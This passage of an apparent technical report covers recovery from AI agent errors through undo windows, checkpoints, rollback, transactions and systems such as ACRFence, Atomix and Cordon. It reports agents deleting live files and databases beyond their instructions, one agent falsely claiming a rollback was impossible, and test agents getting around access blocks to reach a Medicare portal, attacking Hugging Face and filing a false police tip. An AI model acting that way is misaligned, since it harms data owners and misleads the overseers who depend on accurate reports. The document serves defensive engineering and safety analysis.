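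A developer had reportedly told an AI agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* explains that the agent was clearing out an old test copy that contained links to the live files, and it followed the links and deleted those files too. It then reported the mistake itself, so the developer found out almost at once. But the deletion had also destroyed the project's local version history. Git could still list thousands of file names but not restore their contents, and no other machine had a copy. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, bir geliştiricinin tüm çalışmasını sildi*, a Turkish report on the case, notes that nobody gave a firm account of how much he recovered.

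Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes another case. The developer, Sebastien Guillemot, asked Claude for a script to clean up temporary files safely. The agent deleted his home directory while testing whether the script would refuse to do so. Guillemot stopped the process during the deletion, but too late. He rebuilt most of the data from Git, session logs and other records.

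It is less clear that an agent caused the loss of a finished season of the Swedish television show *The Challenge* in October 2026. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server shortly before the edit vanished. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor" instead of AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. We therefore can't learn much from the case about how agents drift.

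Nobody disputes that the backup system failed. The raw footage survived, so the producers can edit the season again. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* describes this as months of work for hundreds of people. The broadcaster moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027. A quick alarm would not have saved the edit, whoever deleted it, because there was no working copy to restore.

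### When lost data came back

People sometimes give up on data too early because an agent or a support team tells them it is gone. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. The user, investor Jason Lemkin, found out on the ninth day of his project. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's statement that it had "destroyed months of work".

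Lemkin got the data back, even though the agent had claimed that a rollback was impossible. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually, while Lemkin wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY (2025) that "the rollback did work". Either way, the agent was wrong, and if Lemkin had believed it, the data would have been lost permanently. Replit has since improved its rollback systems and separated development databases from production ones.

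In the PocketOS case, early reports described a total loss because Railway had initially indicated that it couldn't recover the database or any backups. By 27 April, three days after the deletion, Railway's chief executive had told Crane that the data was back, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also says the customer has all its data again.

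Abdelwahab also explains why the data looked lost. Someone who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. Deletion through the API took effect immediately, with no undo option, and also made the customer's backups appear unavailable. But Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, whether or not customers set up their own. The company has since given API deletions the same 48-hour window and delayed the deletion of backups.

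For those three days, though, rental firms had to work without their data. Crane said that they lost reservations and new sign-ups, and that some couldn't find records for people arriving to collect their cars. Restoring the database recovered the records but couldn't fix the rentals that had already gone wrong.

Other Railway customers have been less fortunate. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* having deleted the wrong database volume with the same API call. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The reply didn't mention disaster backups, so it is unclear whether one existed or anyone looked for it. The customer may not have been using an agent, but the technical situation was the same.

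A later customer asked Railway to repeat the PocketOS rescue (docrocket-mad, 2026, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). This time, a command run inside the database had emptied it but left the storage volume in place. The reply on Railway's forum was that the safeguards cover deleting a whole volume, not commands a customer runs inside a working database, and that Railway couldn't help without the customer's own backups. An agent can easily issue either kind of command, but Railway's new 48-hour window covers only volume deletion.

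In Waghmare and Sufi's terms, the PocketOS deletion turned out to be R3, hard to recover, because recovery depended on help from another company. Nobody at PocketOS could have known this from the tool itself. A company that lets agents manage its databases should find out in advance which copies its hosting provider keeps, which deletions they cover and how long they last. After a deletion, it should ask the provider to check those copies before anyone starts rebuilding the data or overwrites what remains.

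### Intrusions that took weeks to find

The cases that took longest to discover were mostly AI developers' own tests, in which agents reached other organisations' systems. The table gives the dates for four cases from 2026.

| Incident | When the agents acted | When the developer knew | When those affected or the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | Agency read the warning on 11 September |
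| Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| Three organisations reached during security tests (Anthropic) | From April | By 30 July | Public on 30 July |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July | Late September | Early October |

The Medicare case is the best documented because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and messages about it. An internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it got into a public statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, this happened early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

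OpenAI's security team found the incident in a retrospective review of billions of evaluation and training runs, and had recorded it internally by 12 August, up to 54 days later. The system that checked coding sessions within 30 minutes was already in use by then, but it may not have covered this run, which was an internal evaluation. A short detection delay for one group of agents is weak evidence of a short delay for others.

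OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to warn the agency. It emailed a public inbox on 10 September, and staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, during their daily check. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials heard about the incident nine days after the email was sent. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that government minister Katy Gallagher accepted that the agency could manage the inbox better.

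Before it turned to the Medicare portal, the agent had tried and failed to reach non-public data at another Australian health agency. The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent ran into repeated blocks on the portal and got around them. The onset, as defined here, was the first attempt to reach data it had no permission for, so a faster monitor could have raised an alarm before any successful access.

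OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or credentials, deleted data or kept its access. The agent had created a small test file, which can be deleted, but it had also read parts of internal files, and that disclosure can't be undone. The long delay left the weakness unfixed for about 12 weeks without the agency's knowledge, and anyone else who found it during that time could have used it.

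In late July, OpenAI disclosed that many of its agents had left a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. It then moved to contain them.

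Hugging Face could respond to an intrusion without knowing who was behind it, but only OpenAI could shut down the agents. Detecting the intrusion therefore let Hugging Face respond sooner, but did not shorten the time until the agents were shut down.

Anthropic's three intrusions began with a misunderstanding. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that the company had told its models they had no internet access during cybersecurity tests, but the set-up with an evaluation partner left them connected to the public web. One unreleased model stopped, without needing a monitor, when it realised its target was a real organisation. That is the shortest delay in any of these cases, but Anthropic cautions that more testing is needed.

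The earliest of the three cases dates to April, and Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July, up to about four months later. The company may have known about it earlier, so this is an upper limit on the detection delay. In one of the cases, according to the Anadolu Agency, software that a model had published ran on 15 outside systems, and withdrawing the software can't undo that.

The false police tip did little damage but took even longer to find than the Medicare access. During an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a real form about an unsolved homicide and claimed to have seen someone matching a description. Anthropic discovered this and several similar incidents in late September, and told the police in early October. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

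A police force can discard a false tip once it learns the truth, but detectives may act on it until then. A tip that is easy to correct after an hour could mislead an investigation for two months if it goes unnoticed. The 20 visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted through the US State Department's website did no lasting harm. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that all were incomplete and the department didn't process them.

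### What a faster alarm would have changed

In the fast cases, the deletion was over before a person could respond, so a later alarm could at most speed up recovery. The outcome depended on whether a copy survived somewhere the deletion didn't reach. PocketOS recovered because its host had a copy. The developer who lost 48,218 files learned of the loss within two minutes but apparently had no copy to restore from.

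In the slow cases, a faster alarm could have made a large difference to the repair, because most undo windows are much shorter than the delays. If the agent on the Medicare portal had deleted files instead of reading them, the windows at Google (seven days by default), Railway (48 hours) and AWS (six days in which it might still recover a deleted database) would all have expired by the time OpenAI recorded the incident, up to 54 days later. A versioned bucket or a permanent snapshot would still have allowed recovery.

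OpenAI's discovery also wouldn't have been enough to start the repair, since usually only a system's owner can restore its data. Services Australia read the email about 84 days after the access. Even with Google's longest soft-delete period of 90 days, the agency would have had about six days left to work out what had happened and restore the files. When an agent damages someone else's system, the undo window has to cover both the detection delay and the time it takes to warn the owner.

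We can't calculate an average detection delay from these incidents because they are only a handful of cases that attracted attention. Fast deletions are easy to notice because something people need has disappeared, but an agent that only reads data or submits a form leaves far less to notice. If OpenAI hadn't gone back through its old runs, the Medicare access might never have been counted. An AI expert cited by Mint suspects that the leading companies have had other undetected or undisclosed incidents.

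The missing cases probably include some of the longest delays, which matter most when deciding how long to hold actions. A company that based its hold on known incidents would probably make it too short. However, no business could hold every message and payment for the 54 days that the Medicare access may have gone unnoticed.

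## Checkpoints and rollback

A checkpoint is a saved state of a system, and a rollback returns the system to that state. Unlike a hold, keeping checkpoints for weeks or months doesn't slow the agent down. Rollback works best when one system holds everything the agent changed and nobody else has worked on it since.

### How a checkpoint works

The simplest checkpoint is a full copy. A program copies every file to a second location, and a rollback copies everything back. At 500 MB a second, copying 100 GB takes more than three minutes, and the agent may keep working during that time. If the agent moves a file from a folder the program hasn't copied yet to one it has, the copy won't contain that file. The program therefore has to pause the agent or read from a frozen view of the disk.

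A copy-on-write snapshot provides a frozen view:

1. The storage system keeps a list of the blocks (small pieces of data) that make up the disk. To take a snapshot, it saves this list and copies no data, so the snapshot is almost instant.
2. When the agent later changes a block, the system keeps the old version and stores the new one elsewhere.
3. To roll back, the system returns to the saved list.

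If the agent changes 2 GB on a 100 GB disk, the snapshot takes up only about 2 GB. But it shares the unchanged blocks with the live disk, so destroying the disk also destroys any snapshot stored only on it.

A version history, such as Git's, saves the contents of chosen files each time a person or program records a version. Many coding agents keep one in a hidden "shadow" repository, separate from the project's own history. A rollback restores the old contents of one file or all of them.

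A database branch applies copy-on-write to a database. It starts identical to the original, and later changes to one don't affect the other. If the agent works only in the branch, deleting the branch undoes everything the agent did there. If the agent worked in the original, engineers may be able to create a branch from a moment before the drift began and switch the application to it, provided the database service has kept its log of changes that far back.

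| Checkpoint | Files | Running programs | Databases | Remote services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy of a disk | Yes | No | Only if the database pauses during the copy | No |
| Copy-on-write disk snapshot | Yes | No | If all their data is on that disk | No |
| Version history | Tracked files only | No | No | No |
| Database branch | No | No | That database only | No |
| Snapshot of a whole machine, including memory | Yes | Yes | Those on the machine | No |

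Saving the whole machine covers the most but adds more overhead. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a full checkpoint after every turn as correct but with too much overhead when many agents share hardware. *DeltaBox* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that saves and restores an agent's isolated environment within milliseconds, so overhead may become less of an obstacle.

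*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 checkpoint systems for agents. Some save the agent's conversation and progress, others save project files, and the broadest save a whole machine. In all of them, a rollback leaves remote services and the lasting effects of the agent's actions unchanged, and faster snapshots don't remove this limit.

### What coding agents' checkpoints leave out

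Many built-in checkpoints cover only the changes an agent makes with its file-editing tools. According to Claude Code's documentation, rewinding can't undo changes made by shell commands, which can copy, move and delete files. Tabnine's command-line agent doesn't take a checkpoint before a shell command. VS Code's list of pending agent edits also omits changes made by commands and scripts, according to *Review and revert agent changes*. An agent usually deletes a whole folder with a shell command, so these tools often can't undo the worst accidents.

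Tabnine normally takes its checkpoints while the agent waits for approval, so it takes none if the user has turned approvals off. The user then loses both the chance to refuse an action and the checkpoint that could have undone it.

According to Wu, Li and colleagues, the coding agent Cline saves the whole project folder after file edits and terminal commands. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, takes a checkpoint before commands it recognises as destructive, but leaves out files larger than 10 MB.

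Rewinding Claude Code also usually doesn't undo edits made by subagents that the main agent has given parts of a task to. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents* (2026) calls the same problem in Cursor a known issue and recommends using Git. Cursor's cloud agents have no restore button because their changes happen in a remote environment, according to a reply in another thread, *Restore Checkpoint not an option* (2026).

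Claude Code also skips linked files when it restores a checkpoint, and Kiro, a coding agent from AWS, doesn't track files outside the working directory. An agent that follows a link out of its project, as in one of the deletions described earlier, can therefore do damage that the checkpoint doesn't cover.

Replit's *checkpoints and rollbacks* documentation describes checkpoints that include the project files, the database and the AI's context, but says a rollback reverts the database only if the user chooses that option. A user who overlooks it gets the old code with the new data.

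Claude Code takes a checkpoint before each user prompt. If an agent works well for 40 minutes after a prompt and then drifts for five, the latest clean checkpoint is from before the prompt, and restoring it also discards the 40 minutes of good work. Users of both Claude Code and Cursor are told to rely on Git for permanent history.

### How long to keep checkpoints

Suppose an agent starts corrupting a project's files at 10:00 and a monitor raises an alarm at 10:40. The company takes a snapshot every 15 minutes and keeps each one for 30 minutes.

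| Snapshot | Contents | At 10:40 |
|---|---|---|
| 9:50 | Clean | Deleted at 10:20 |
| 10:05 | 5 minutes of drift | Deleted at 10:35 |
| 10:20 | 20 minutes of drift | Available |
| 10:35 | 35 minutes of drift | Available |

The company has two snapshots from before the alarm, and both contain the damage. It needed the 9:50 snapshot, which it deleted 20 minutes before anyone knew something was wrong.

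A rollback has to reach back before the onset, so the company must keep snapshots for longer than the exposure time. It also has to allow for not knowing exactly when the drift began. Suppose someone stops the agent at 10:45, and the logs show only that the onset was between 9:40 and 10:00. A snapshot from 9:50 might then already contain damage, so the safe choice is the last one from before 9:40. With a snapshot every 15 minutes, that one could date from almost 15 minutes earlier still. Therefore:

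retention ≥ exposure time + uncertainty about onset + time between checkpoints = 45 + 20 + 15 = 80 minutes

If the alarm automatically suspends the deletion of old snapshots, the company doesn't have to count the five minutes it took to stop the agent when deciding how long to keep snapshots. With logs good enough to place the onset at exactly 10:00, the company could also have restored the 9:50 snapshot and lost less good work.

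A rollback may have to restore the agent's context to an earlier point than its files. In Chen's example, compaction removes the rule against emailing outsiders some time before the agent emails the contract. Restoring the context to the moment before the email brings back a summary without the rule, and the agent may send the contract again. The restored context has to come from before the cause of the drift, or someone has to put the rule back by hand.

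Some tools limit the number of checkpoints instead of their age. Hermes keeps 20 per project by default and takes at most one per folder in each turn of the conversation. If an agent drifts while editing a project with a single folder, the last clean checkpoint disappears after 20 more turns with edits. A busier agent uses up those turns sooner, so the company has less time to notice the drift while the damage builds up faster.

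Checkpoints can cover a long enough period without all being kept. One every 15 minutes for 90 days would be 8,640 snapshots. Keeping the 15-minute snapshots for a day and one per day for 90 days takes only 186, and still allows for delays as long as the 84 days in the Medicare case. However, rolling back to a daily snapshot can discard almost a day of good work from before the drift began.

### Edits made after the agent's mistake

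Rolling back further also increases the risk of erasing what other people have done since, as happened when Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file. In their full test, they tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit on four versions of the file in four situations, making 48 observations. All four versions behaved the same way.

| Situation | Restore the whole snapshot | Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Three-way merge |
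|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Later edit to another paragraph | Later edit erased | File left as it is | Only the agent's edit removed |
| Later edit to the same line | Later edit erased | File left as it is | File left as it is |
| No copy available beforehand | Agent's edit blocked | Agent's edit blocked | Agent's edit blocked |

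A three-way merge compares the file before the agent's edit, the file just after it and the current file. The difference between the first two is the agent's work, and the difference between the last two is everyone else's. The merge can remove the agent's changes and keep everyone else's only if the two sets don't overlap.

A clean merge can still produce a wrong document. Suppose an agent changes a refund period from 30 to 90 days, and a colleague adds a paragraph elsewhere explaining the 90 days to customers. The merge restores the 30 days but keeps the explanation, so the document contradicts itself.

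The same approach works for database rows. Waghmare and Sufi saved a row's old value before the agent changed it, then ran a reverse update that took effect only if the row hadn't changed since. The update restored the row even when someone had edited a different row in the meantime, and changed nothing when someone had edited the same row. In all these tests the edits came one after another, so they don't show what happens if a colleague saves a file during the rollback.

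Comparing files isn't enough to confirm a rollback. In the earlier Git example, undoing a commit returned the files, the staging area (the changes selected for the next commit) and the branch to their earlier state, but lost the markers of a pending merge. If someone then committed again, Git would record an ordinary commit with no link to the other branch, and might later try to merge the same changes again.

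For anything larger than a few files, engineers can restore the checkpoint alongside the live system, compare the two, and copy back only what the agent damaged. This takes longer than rolling everything back, but it preserves orders that customers placed after the drift began.

### When the agent goes back and the world doesn't

Suppose an agent pays Bob $500, and its software crashes before saving a new checkpoint. The software then restores the last checkpoint, saved just before the payment. The agent's context contains the approval for the payment but no record of it being made, so the agent pays Bob again.

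This example comes from *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Banks' standard defence against such repeats is to check each request's unique ID and ignore the request if that ID has already arrived. An ordinary program that retries a payment sends the same ID again, but a language model rewrites the whole request and may make up a new ID, in which case the bank treats the retry as a separate payment.

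Zheng and colleagues tested whether restoring a checkpoint could make an agent repeat a payment, using a simulated bank and Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B. The agent paid twice in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten without one. They placed the checkpoint right before the payment, so the result shows that the problem is easy to trigger but doesn't measure how often it happens in practice. They also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found that none guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

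To prevent a second payment after a rollback, ordinary software, rather than the model, can create the payment request's ID, for example from the invoice number. The retried request then has the same ID as the first, so the service can recognize it as a duplicate. This works only with services that check for duplicates, and most email systems don't.

Changing the order of the steps doesn't solve the problem. If the software pays before recording the payment, a crash between the two steps leads to a second payment, and if it records the payment first, a crash means that Bob never gets his money. Wu, Li and colleagues tried both orders in 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed online resources, and deliberately caused a failure between the two steps. Recovery repeated or skipped an effect in 90 of the workflows when the action came first and in 93 when the record came first.

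Restoring a checkpoint can cause problems besides duplicate actions. If an agent requests a new access key and then returns to a checkpoint from before the request, it requests another. The first key still works, but the agent has no record of it and won't revoke it. An old checkpoint can also contain outdated information, such as a recipient list that includes someone who has since left the company.

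Wu, Li and colleagues restored a random checkpoint in 1,735 runs of five checkpoint systems. In 67.2% of runs, the checkpoint had left out something the agent later had to rely on. In 28.2%, the restored parts came from different moments, such as old files combined with a later record that the tests had passed. They found forgotten outside effects in only 2.3% of runs, but few of the benchmark tasks involved outside effects, and the rate is probably much higher for an agent that pays invoices all day. All the mismatches they counted could change the result of a task, but most needn't cause harm.

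### A record that survives the rollback

Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible tool calls outside the checkpoint, so that a rollback doesn't erase it. Their design, ACRFence, sits between the agent and its tools and works as follows:

1. Whenever the agent makes an irreversible call, ACRFence records the tool, the values passed to it and the circumstances.
2. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log. It ignores details that normally vary, such as request IDs and times, and looks at those that express intent, such as the amount and the recipient.
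3. If the new call means the same as an old one, ACRFence doesn't execute it and returns the recorded response.
4. If the call differs in intent, ACRFence blocks it, shows the earlier entry and requires an explicit decision to start a new branch of the run.
5. If the call reuses an approval or credential that the agent has already spent, ACRFence tells the agent so before the call goes out.

In the example, the second request to pay Bob $500 has a new ID but the same amount and recipient. The agent gets the original receipt back and carries on, and Bob gets paid once.

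The log is also useful when the first payment was the mistake. If an agent paid the wrong supplier and someone rolls the agent back, the corrected payment has a different recipient, so ACRFence stops it and shows the earlier payment. Without the log, the agent might pay the right supplier while nobody remembers to ask the wrong one for the money. People still have to offset such effects separately, but they can use the log to find them.

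Zheng and colleagues haven't built or tested ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes or be deceived. For example, a customer might owe Bob $500 for March and another $500 for April. If the model treats the April payment as a repeat, the agent will report a payment that never happened. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) tests five frameworks and provides a working repair of the same general kind.

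### Rolling back the world but keeping the lesson

A full rollback also removes what the agent learned from its mistake, so the same model with the same context may well make the same choice again. If the rollback leaves the context intact, though, the context will contain claims that are now false, such as "I have already moved the file".

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restores the environment and the agent's context but carries over a short memory. The system saves a checkpoint before each action. A reviewer, which is another call to the same language model, checks the run every few steps and when the agent asks for help. If the reviewer decides on a rollback, a selector looks for the latest checkpoint that does not contain the cause of the failure. Before restoring the checkpoint, the system records in the memory the goal,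 general facts about the environment, what earlier attempts achieved and why the last one failed. The memory leaves out the agent's current situation, which comes from the checkpoint.

They compared this with other methods on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and research questions that require tools. The table gives average success rates.

| Model | No recovery method | Lessons without rollback (Reflexion) | Rollback (GA-Rollback) | Rollback with retained lessons |
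|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 39.2% | 43.9% | 41.0% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9% | 58.1% | 47.7% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.9% | 73.5% | 70.0% | 76.5% |

The combined method had the best average for every model and lost only one of nine individual comparisons, to Reflexion on the research questions. GA-Rollback did worse than no recovery with two of the three models. In the science experiments, GA-Rollback rolled back about three times per task, compared with about once for the combined method. Each rollback uses steps from a limited budget, so rolling back too readily can do more harm than good.

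For a more direct comparison, the science experiments with DeepSeek-V3 were also run with parts of the new method switched off. The success rate was 70.5% with lessons only, 69.4% with rollback only and 76.8% with both. This is fairly good evidence that lessons and rollback complement each other.

The tests measured task completion, not harm, and nearly everything the agents changed could be restored. A lesson kept after a rollback could also preserve the cause of the drift. For example, if an agent followed instructions planted in a web page, a summary of the failed attempt might still contain them, so someone should check the memory after a suspected hijacking.

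### Protecting checkpoints and evidence

Rollback can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. Restoring the whole machine also reverts its logs, which may erase the entries that show when the drift began. Investigators then can't tell which customers the agent contacted or how far back the next rollback should go. The simplest precaution is to take a snapshot of the damaged state before restoring the clean one. After a rollback, Replit's users can also roll forward to a later checkpoint.

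People can also misuse rollback. Zheng and colleagues describe an employee who gets a manager's approval to delete one customer's data, has the agent delete it, and then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval. The agent still has the approval but no record of using it, so the employee tells it to delete another customer's data. The misuse shows up only if someone compares the approvals with the deletions. In their tests, both attempts to reuse an approval succeeded when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but every attempt failed when the server kept its own list of used approvals.

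A drifting agent could do similar damage without intending to deceive. It might delete old snapshots to free up disk space, or roll back a shared folder to fix its own error and erase an afternoon of a colleague's work. In Yu and colleagues' system, the agent can only request a rollback and give a reason, while the reviewer and selector decide whether to roll back and how far. But the reviewer and selector are the same model as the agent, so they may share its mistakes.

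The best answer to these objections is to keep logs and backups outside the agent's authority. The software around the agent should write the log and send it to a separate system where the agent can add entries but not change them. Backups should be in a different account, with credentials the agent never receives and a retention period that nobody can shorten. Separate copies like these saved PocketOS's data.

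Some evidence supports this approach. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) found that operating-system defences, including regular backups, worked against most of the attacks it tested. The operating system couldn't distinguish the small remainder from normal activity.

If a customer asks a company to delete their data, copies may survive in a protected backup that nobody can change for 90 days, and restoring that backup brings the data back. The company therefore needs to keep a list of deletion requests outside the backup so that it can repeat the deletions after a rollback. A locked backup made after drift began also preserves any damage the agent had done by then, so the retention rule applies to backups as well as snapshots.

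## Transactions, held effects and compensation

A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them become final or none do. Suppose a shop's software moves $40 of store credit from one customer's account to another. It subtracts the amount from the first account, adds it to the second and then commits, which makes both changes final. If the program crashes after the subtraction but before the commit, the database uses its log to undo the transfer, and the first customer still has the $40.

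Transactions are attractive for agents because an agent that drifts inside one does no lasting harm to the database until the commit. But this protection covers only the database. According to *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), a paper on multi-agent systems, the commit covers the shared store's own records, while emails, payments and calls to other companies' services go out one by one during the operation, and aborting the commit doesn't retract them.

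Two-phase commit lets several databases commit together. A coordinator asks every participant whether it is ready, and gives the final order only if all of them agree. Each participant must be able to promise that it is ready and then wait. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Atomix* that ordinary web services and mail servers don't support this.

### The output-commit problem

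Engineers of fault-tolerant computers ran into this limit, known as the output-commit problem, long before there were AI agents. If a cash machine's computer crashes and returns to a saved state, the customer still has the banknotes it paid out. A system that may roll back therefore has to delay its output to the outside world until the state that produced the output is certain not to need to be undone.

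The delay is short for crashes. Once the log of everything that led to the output is on disk, the computer can always rebuild that state after a crash, so it can release the cash within a fraction of a second. With a drifting agent, the rollback happens because someone discovers a mistake, perhaps hours later, and logging cannot rule that out. Under the same principle, the system would then have to hold the output for the detection delay plus the response time.

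A common way to build a hold is the transactional outbox. Instead of sending an email, the software adds a row describing the email to an outbox table, in the same transaction that changes the customer's record. If the transaction aborts, the row disappears along with the change. After the commit, a separate program reads the table and sends the email. That program can also hold each message for a set time, for example 30 minutes, and skip any that someone has cancelled.

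The outbox has to be the agent's only route to outside systems. If the agent can also reach the bank through a command line with saved credentials, it can make a payment without writing to the outbox table.

### Sagas

Databases often lock the records that a transaction is using, so a transaction that runs for hours can block others that need the same records. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting such a job into a sequence of short transactions. Each one commits as soon as it finishes, and other transactions can run in between. The database system guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or compensating transactions make up for the part that ran.

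If a job has three steps T₁, T₂ and T₃, and the third fails, the system runs the compensating steps for the first two in reverse:

T₁, T₂, (T₃ fails), C₂, C₁

Suppose an agent books a hotel and a train, then finds that the flight is full. The saga cancels the train and then the hotel. This reverse sequence matters when a later step depends on an earlier one. For example, if an agent creates a customer account and then adds an order to it, the saga has to remove the order before it can remove the account.

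With a saga, unlike a database's own rollback, others can see and act on the changes before they are undone. By the time a hotel booking is cancelled, the hotel may have turned away another guest, and it may charge a cancellation fee.

### Where compensation fails

Many actions have no inverse. Waghmare and Sufi classify 115 tools in their registry as irreversible and only 18 as compensable, so for many tools a saga would have no suitable compensating action to run.

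The compensating step can also fail. A refund request may time out, or a hotel may refuse a cancellation. Mohammadi and colleagues ran 600 test transactions with compensations set to fail 30% of the time, and 43 ended with effects that hadn't been reversed. Their software reported all 43 correctly. When they switched off the part that tracks these effects and repeated the test, it reported all 600 transactions as clean, although 36 weren't. Software should therefore check that a reversal worked before reporting it as successful.

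Sometimes nobody knows whether an action took effect and needs compensating. In all 12 held-out tasks of *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents recover from failures, the software fails after a change has taken effect but before the agent receives confirmation. In one task, the agent sends an urgent call to someone's pager through a service that can't detect duplicates, so the person may get two calls or none, as with the payment to Bob.

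Even a working inverse may come too late if others have already acted on the change. To limit the damage, Ding and colleagues recommend linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. Someone who later finds that a customer record was wrong can then use the links to find which payments and emails relied on it. Few systems do this, as only 27 of the 435 works Ding and colleagues surveyed offer any rollback mechanism.

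### Atomix: releasing effects when earlier work has finished

Atomix combines compensation with holds. It sits between the agent and its tools, and treats a group of related calls as one transaction:

1. **Record.** A small piece of code around each tool, called an adapter, notes what the call reads, what it may change and whether anyone can undo the effect. Reversible calls, such as a hotel booking with free cancellation, run immediately, and the agent gets the real reply. The adapter holds emails and bank transfers, and tells the agent that they are queued.
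2. **Seal.** When all the calls have returned, the software that coordinates the agents closes the transaction. If a tool tries to add another effect after that, Atomix aborts the transaction.
3. **Wait.** Atomix waits until no earlier work that touches the same resources can still arrive.
4. **Release.** Atomix sends the held emails and transfers and accepts the other effects as final. If it has to abort instead, it discards the held calls and runs compensations for the rest in reverse order.

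The third step matters when several agents work at once. Each transaction T has a number, e(T), that gives its place in the order. Each resource r, such as a customer's account, has a marker called frontier(r). The coordinating software raises the marker to a given number only when every transaction with a lower number that touches the resource has finished. T can commit when:

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T has read or may change

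Suppose a refund is numbered 8 and involves an order and an account. The order's marker is at 8, but the account's is at 6 because another agent is still working on it. Atomix holds the refund until the account's marker also reaches 8. If the other agent changed any data the refund was based on, Atomix aborts the refund and retries it with the new data.

Mohammadi and colleagues compared Atomix with their own versions of older methods, built for the same test system. In one test, GPT-4.1 handled 30 simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, with faults in 30% of its tool calls. A task counted as clean if it succeeded without leftovers or duplicates. In another test, they counted how many of 500 emails were sent when the workflow should have aborted first.

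| Method | Clean tasks with 30% faults | Emails wrongly sent (of 500) | Code needed per tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57% | 0 | 17 lines |
| Restore a checkpoint and replay | 53% | 200 | Not applicable |
| Saga | 7% | 400 | About 30 lines |
| Reserve, then confirm or cancel | 3% | 0 | About 50 lines |
| Lock, log and roll back | 3% | 0 | About 30 lines |
| No transactions | 0% | 500 | None |

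All of the methods delivered the 500 emails that should have gone out, so Atomix didn't get its zero by blocking everything.

In the email tests, the saga leaked emails in four of the five situations that led to an abort, because it sends first and compensates afterwards. Replaying from a checkpoint leaked them after tool failures and timeouts, when it repeated calls. Two older methods did as well as Atomix once they had custom code for the email tool. Holding emails back prevents the leak, and Atomix's advantage is that it takes less work to add to each tool.

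Atomix's lead in fault recovery is less clear. It completed 17 tasks and checkpoint replay completed 16, a statistical tie, as was a larger comparison with a 10% fault rate. The method that locks, logs and rolls back did much better on simulated websites, where it reached 48% against 57% for Atomix. The tests also used far higher fault rates than most real systems would face.

Atomix depends on correct labels. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the email tool, 300 of the 500 emails got out because the software had no instruction to hold them. This is a serious weakness, since labels for agents' tools often disagree. Errors are safer when an adapter reports that a call touches more than it does, because agents wait unnecessarily but nothing gets out.

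When two irreversible effects are held together, one can still succeed and the other fail. If Atomix releases a payment and the mail server then rejects the email that explains it, the payment stands. Atomix retries the email a limited number of times, then stops and records which effect went out.

### Cordon: checking the steps together

Tool calls that look harmless individually can cause harm together. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent investigating a system failure. The agent reads logs containing a secret access key, summarises them and posts the summary to a company chat channel, which can expose the key. Reading logs, writing summaries and notifying colleagues are all part of the agent's job, so a guard that checks one call at a time is unlikely to block any of them.

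Cordon treats the whole task as a transaction. The agent edits files in a shadow copy of its workspace, where only it can see the changes. Cordon holds messages and other outside actions in an outbox. It also records which earlier results each result came from, so it can trace a chat message back to a log containing a key even if a summary has reworded everything. Before anything takes effect, a validation program checks the complete set of steps against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the company's rules. Cordon then either applies the file changes and releases the messages, or discards both.

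Chen, Dong and colleagues tested this on 45 workflows with risky steps, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They combined nine kinds of existing defence, such as prompt filters, sandboxes and output scanners, with five kinds of risk:

- direct writes to sensitive files
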